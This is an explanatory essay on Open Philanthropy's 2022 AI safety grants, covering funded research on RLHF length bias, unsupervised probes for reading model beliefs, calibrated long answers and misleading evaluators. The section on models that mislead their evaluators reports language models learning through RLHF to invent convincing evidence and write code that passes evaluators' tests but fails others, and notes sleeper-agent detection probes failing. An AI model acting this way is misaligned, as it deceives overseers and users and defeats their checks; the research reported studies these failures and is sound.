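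RLHF has two stages. First, developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, the reward model R gives the probability that y₁ is better as exp R(x, y₁) / (exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)). Developers then train the language model to write answers that get high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Researchers already knew that RLHF makes answers longer, and longer answers may contain more useful information. To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. The win rates below show how often a simulated judge preferred the trained model's answers to those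 of the model before RLHF.

| Preference data | Average length before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate with normal reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: questions with human ratings | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange: technical questions with user votes | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD: conversations with automatic labels | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

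On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. On all three datasets, a reward based only on length worked about as well as one learned from preferences. The simulated judge consisted of OpenAI models, which may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model had much less effect on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggested that when a model has to write more without straying far from its original style, it learns to give fuller descriptions.

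The reward models favored longer answers more strongly than the preference data alone justified. Always choosing the longer answer would match the labels only 56% to 63% of the time, yet among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. By following individual examples through training, the researchers found that the models learned little from most of them. The examples the models learned confidently were mostly those in which the longer answer was preferred, and many of their confident mistakes came from favoring the longer answer when the shorter one was preferred.

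No remedy worked on every dataset. Balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often worked on Stack Exchange, where the trained model wrote shorter answers than before RLHF and beat the normally trained model 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced data predicted preferences barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

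The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, small even in 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's leading systems. The failure also differs from the one Cotra described, because the raters were able to judge the answers and anyone can see that an answer is long. The reward model lost most of the information in their judgments when it learned from them. Debate could improve those judgments, but it would not stop a reward model from reducing them to a preference for length.

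### The other feedback grantees

Good Ventures lists Faramarz Fekri and the other remaining feedback grantees without project titles, so any link between their grants and particular papers is a guess based on subject and date. Yoav Artzi's grant at Cornell may have supported his work with Alane Suhr on agents that learn to follow instructions by using feedback from users during live interactions. Mohit Iyyer's group at the University of Massachusetts has studied how people and automatic measures evaluate long answers, which fits the human feedback direction.

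The best candidate for Victor Veitch's funded work fits interpretability better than human feedback. With Kiho Park and Yo Joong Choe at the University of Chicago, he studied the idea that language models represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal numbers. They defined these directions using pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen". Researchers use directions both to detect a concept in a model and to steer the model towards it. The three showed that a suitable definition of distance and angle connects these two uses. Someone who could reliably read a concept from a model's internal state would depend less on judging its answers, but the work does not produce a reward signal.

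Daniel Kang's group at Illinois found that users could remove much of the protection that human feedback training had given a leading commercial model. This suggests that the effects of good feedback may not last once other people can modify the model.

Kang and Gabriel Recchia, the independent researcher on the first list of grantees, both appear to have received follow-on grants. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $408,000 to Modulo Research, Recchia's organisation. If this was a follow-on grant, Open Philanthropy was still funding him a few months before his name disappeared from the list, so it is less likely that his original project had gone badly. Open Philanthropy gave Illinois $800,000 in January 2024 for benchmarks that measure how well language models can hack, and gave Kang another $265,000 in April 2025. The hacking benchmarks are closer to the call's direction on measuring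 risks than to the direction that first funded Kang.

### The small number of grants for measuring risks

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the part of the call on measuring and forecasting risks, and thought good projects in the area could use "$10 million or more". The only grantees listed under it are David McAllester and Michael Wellman. At the usual limit of $1 million each, their grants would total at most $2 million.

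Steinhardt argued that few people want to build harmful AI, so clear measurements of a danger would make it easier to find money and people to reduce it. He doubted that more conceptual arguments would persuade machine learning researchers who found deception or extreme reward hacking far-fetched. He thought examples that became more common as models grew would be more convincing. Because the worst failures may not appear until a system is capable enough to fool everyone, he proposed studying weaker versions now, for instance by training a model with rushed crowdworkers as supervisors and having more careful people check what they missed. Repeating this with larger models would show how much more careful supervisors need to be as models become more capable.

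McAllester, at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, is best known for mathematical guarantees about how well learning algorithms perform on new data. Wellman, at Michigan, studies strategic behaviour among software agents, including automated traders. Open Philanthropy's entry gives no titles for their projects, and their research areas are too broad to show what they measured.

The reasons for the small number are unclear. Researchers may have sent few proposals because many of the risks had no agreed definition, and measuring them would have meant inventing one. Or the proposals may have been weak by Steinhardt's standards. He wanted reproducible measurements, with proper controls, that would help predict how future systems would behave. He did not count anecdotes, thought experiments or theorems as measurements, nor methods for improving performance, which machine learning researchers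 publish most often.

Part of the shortfall may also come from how Open Philanthropy sorted the grants. Singhal and colleagues measured a form of reward hacking, one of the risks named under the direction on measuring risks, but Durrett's grant is listed under human feedback. New York University's grant for testing truthfulness probably came under truthful and honest AI. The call therefore paid for more measurement than the two entries listed under measuring risks.

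Open Philanthropy also funded such work outside the call. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a three-year grant of $1,111,000 for Steinhardt's own research on robustness and related subjects. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a later call for work on evaluating AI capabilities, recounts that Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023. Illinois received its grant for hacking benchmarks two months after that invitation. These later programmes show that the funder remained interested in measurement, but they could explain why it chose so few projects in early 2022 only if it was already planning them.

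## Grants for truthful and honest AI, and grants outside the four directions

Open Philanthropy's fourth research direction covers truthful and honest AI. A truthful AI system avoids saying false things, and an honest one says only what it believes. Owain Evans, who wrote the full description of this direction, gave the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round to do well on science quizzes.

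Researchers can test truthfulness by comparing a system's statements with the facts, but only where somebody knows the facts. They could in principle test honesty on any subject, but they would first have to find out what the system believes. Evans warned that it can be unclear what it means for a language model to believe anything. For example, if OpenAI's GPT-3 can predict that a scientist would answer "Yes" to a question and a layperson "No", it is unclear whether GPT-3 knows that the answer is yes.

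The work that best matches the grants to Dan Klein, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Peter Clark is mainly about honesty, because it involves reading a model's beliefs or making them consistent. Colin Raffel's and He He's work is mainly about truthfulness, and Tatsunori Hashimoto's combines the two. David Blei's group studied moral beliefs, which are harder to check against facts. Open Philanthropy's database entry does not describe David Krueger's project.

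### Reading beliefs from a model's internal state

Klein's best-known paper on the subject, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues), appeared in December 2022, eight months after the award. The only Open Philanthropy support it acknowledges is an AI fellowship for Collin Burns. The funder therefore paid for some of the work, but Klein's own grant may not have contributed. Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the call's section on measuring risks, was also a co-author.

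Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) answers yes-no questions from a model's hidden states. The method relies on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It uses neither the model's own answers nor examples that people have labelled as true or false.

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and save a hidden state from each.
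3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
4. Train a probe, a very small classifier that turns a hidden state into the probability that the text is true.
5. To answer a question, average the probability of the "Yes" text and one minus the probability of the "No" text.

For each question, training lowers the loss

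L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ the probability that the "No" text is true. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to the "No" version. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. The estimated probability that cats are mammals is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A probe that gave 0.5 to both texts would make the first term zero, but the second term would be 0.25, so training favours definite answers.

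Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including ones on movie reviews, general knowledge and common sense. The table omits one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
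| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. The probe trained with labels was much more accurate than CCS, so the hidden states contained a lot of information that CCS missed.

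The test more relevant to honesty was whether CCS still worked when a model gave wrong answers. Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA appears to have contained correct information that its answers did not reflect. However, the models behaved similarly when the earlier answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Burns and colleagues did not test the method on a model that was actively lying.

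### Whether the method finds knowledge

The cat example also shows a weakness in the loss. If the probe's two probabilities are swapped, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, the loss is still 0.05 but the answer becomes that cats are not mammals. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues labelled the two groups whichever way gave the higher accuracy, and suggested a way to choose without labels.

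*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by following any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, even if the rule has nothing to do with truth. Take such a rule h, for example one that assigns 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to one, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the second term is zero too.

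The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues at Google tested this with movie reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but many perfectly identified the added word, which was the most prominent difference between the texts.

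In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly positive or negative opinion from an invented expert called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. According to the prompt in another test, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies and the rest predicted the right ones, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

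Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the models still represented the right answers, but CCS could not pick them out. Labels solve this problem only where people already know the answers, and an honesty test was appealing because it might work without that knowledge.

Burns had argued that few features in a model would look like truth, so researchers could list them and find the right one. Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be many. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Evans had raised the same problem with the question about the scientist and the layperson. The objection to identifying knowledge by consistency alone is convincing, though the experiments don't prove that the probes had found Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues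 pointed out, a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), which Hadfield-Menell wrote with Liu, Casper and Andreas, is the paper of his that best fits his research direction. It examines what it means when a probe and a model disagree. It found a few cases of deception, but most disagreements seemed to arise because the model's answer and the probe depended on different pathways through the network. A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but weak evidence that it is lying. No acknowledgement yet connects the paper to his grant.

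### Long answers that state their confidence

Hashimoto's group at Stanford has a clearer link to the funder. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, IBM, the US National Science Foundation and others. The subject fits Good Ventures' payment to Stanford for honesty research, and Evans had specifically invited projects to train models to express uncertainty.

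A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 60% of the claims it makes with 60% confidence are true. Researchers already had ways to measure this for short answers, but a long answer contains many claims. Band and colleagues therefore measured the calibration of a reader who uses the model's text to answer a question. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in two stages.

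1. Ask the model to write about the same topic many times. Have another language model combine the results into one paragraph, with confidence levels based on how often each claim appears. Then train the original model to write such paragraphs directly.
2. Have the model write a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question. A simulated reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model receives the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one as its reward.

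If the reader gives one band a 90% chance of being the answer and another 5%, the reward is about −0.1 when the first is correct and −3.0 when the second is. Confident mistakes therefore lower the reward sharply. As with the similar score in Bowman's debate experiments, the best strategy on average is to convey the true probabilities.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the readers' forecasts into groups by confidence. They then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. If a group of forecasts had an average confidence of 75% but only 60% were right, its gap would be 15 percentage points.

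The trained model had a much smaller average gap than a version of Llama 2 trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, and it was at least as accurate. This held for human and simulated readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Its calibration was comparable to that of methods based on GPT-4, which has far more knowledge. The improvement also carried over to 500 short biographies, a task Band and colleagues had not trained the model on.

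In a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the model trained for correctness presented his career as plain fact. The calibrated model gave 75% confidence to his having worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and expressed uncertainty about whether he came from Ireland or Scotland. Byrne was born in South Africa, so the uncertainty would warn a reader to check but did not supply the correct country. Band and colleagues also noted that their calibrated models made more claims that were correct but less precise, which raises measured accuracy without adding knowledge.

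The first stage makes the model report its existing level of confidence, which is closer to honesty. The second rewards the model for helping readers reach the correct answer, which is closer to truthfulness and requires questions with known answers.

### Models that mislead their evaluators

Training for truthfulness can go wrong when the people or programs that assign rewards cannot recognise the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. He He and Bowman were among its co-authors. The subject fits Good Ventures' payment to New York University for testing truthfulness, but the paper has no acknowledgements after its conclusion, so its link to either grant is uncertain.

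The researchers used the same reading comprehension questions as the debate experiments. They first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate answers and arguments that Bowman's group had collected for its 2023 debate paper. They then trained one version with a reward based on human judgments of arguments about these questions, and another with a reward based on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

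For programming problems, the researchers trained another 7-billion-parameter model. In a pilot study, evaluators usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. They then gave 35 people three minutes to evaluate each reading answer, and 10 students ten minutes to evaluate each program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
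|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers, pick misleading quotations and argue more consistently. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the version from before training passed 58.3%.

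These results are more worrying than the preference for long answers that Durrett's group found, because a person can easily notice length. The Chatbot Arena result is the most important of the three, since developers widely use that kind of data and nobody designed it to encourage deception. The programming reward is less typical, because a reward for passing two easy tests obviously encourages shortcuts. Still, that reward agreed with the evaluators' judgments almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with one another. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

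The models were also small, and the evaluators had a hard task. They had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the models' extra training. More time or help from an opposing debater might have reduced the effect.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal state. They adapted a probe that Monte MacDiarmid had developed with colleagues at Anthropic. MacDiarmid is apparently the independent researcher on the first list of interpretability grantees. The original probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such code when given a trigger. On the model trained with ordinary rewards, even an improved version did little better than guessing. A detector that works on artificial deception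 may therefore fail on errors that training has made persuasive. The probe may have failed because the model did not represent its programs as wrong, in which case even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing.

### Other work on truth and belief

There is better evidence that Open Philanthropy funded another paper from He He's group, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). The acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy's support for the work separately from its personal support for one author, and the support for the work was probably He He's grant. The paper proposes that models group the writers of their training text into types, or personas, and learn that some types are more truthful than others. A model could then recognise a true statement as something that a reliable writer would say. If the hypothesis is right, Farquhar and colleagues' objection is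 harder to answer, because a probe that seems to find truth may have found the views of a reliable persona.

Raffel's group measured how well models distinguish accurate summaries of news articles from inaccurate ones. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) tested 23 models on more than 3,500 pairs of summaries. The test was which summary in each pair the model assigned a higher probability given the article, after adjusting for length and for how likely each summary was on its own. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, preferred the accurate summary 72.4% of the time, but only 9.6% of the time when the inaccurate summary was copied from the article. The models also preferred accurate copied summaries to accurate ones in new words, so the low score reflected a preference for copied text rather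 than for inaccuracy.

Tam and colleagues counted a summary as accurate only if the article supported everything in it. A true statement that the article didn't support would fail, so their test is narrower than Evans's idea of truthfulness. The grant probably did not fund this paper, which came out only seven months after the award. Its acknowledgements mention an institute funded by the National Science Foundation but do not mention Open Philanthropy.

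At the Allen Institute for AI, Clark's group tried to make models answer from consistent beliefs. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a system that supports an answer with a chain of statements and checks that the model itself accepts each one. Users judged that more than 70% of the chains clearly showed how the answer followed. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) introduced REFLEX, a system that also changes the beliefs. It maps the logical links between a model's statements, then uses a standard solver to find which statements to switch between true and false to make the whole set as consistent as possible.

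Consistency is useful for honesty because an honest system should not contradict itself later in a conversation, but consistent beliefs can still be false. Both papers match the topic of a dataset on belief and reasoning that Good Ventures apparently paid the institute for, but neither paper is that dataset, and their funding is unconfirmed.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), by Scherrer, Shi, Feder and Blei, lists Open Philanthropy among its funders, which confirms the link to Blei's group at Columbia. The group's link to truthful and honest AI is looser. People disagree about many moral questions, so researchers often cannot score a model's answers as true or false, but they can still study honesty by asking whether the model encodes a stable view and its answers reflect that view.

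*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) acknowledges a gift from Open Philanthropy that partly supported Hashimoto and one co-author. The paper's subject, predicting how models will perform, is closer to the call's direction on measuring and forecasting risks than to truthful and honest AI. The gift may have been the grant for his work on truthful and honest AI, used more broadly than its title suggests, or separate money.

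Krueger's grant is the hardest of the eight to place because he was a late addition to the list and the grant's start date is uncertain.

### The grants to Finn and Payor

Open Philanthropy asked for proposals "that fit within certain research directions", but its 2022 list puts Chelsea Finn and James Payor under "Other". No version of the database entry describes the work Open Philanthropy funded either of them to do.

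Finn is best known for research on robots and on systems that learn new tasks quickly. That might explain why her project did not fit a call with so many examples from language models, but the grant could have been for other work.

The heading "Other" suggests that Open Philanthropy strongly preferred projects in the four directions but did not strictly require them. It placed 22 of the 24 people on the first list under one of the four, so exceptions were rare. But "Other" may have been only a database label. A project that combined interpretability with human feedback, for example, would have met the call's conditions and still been hard to file under a single direction.
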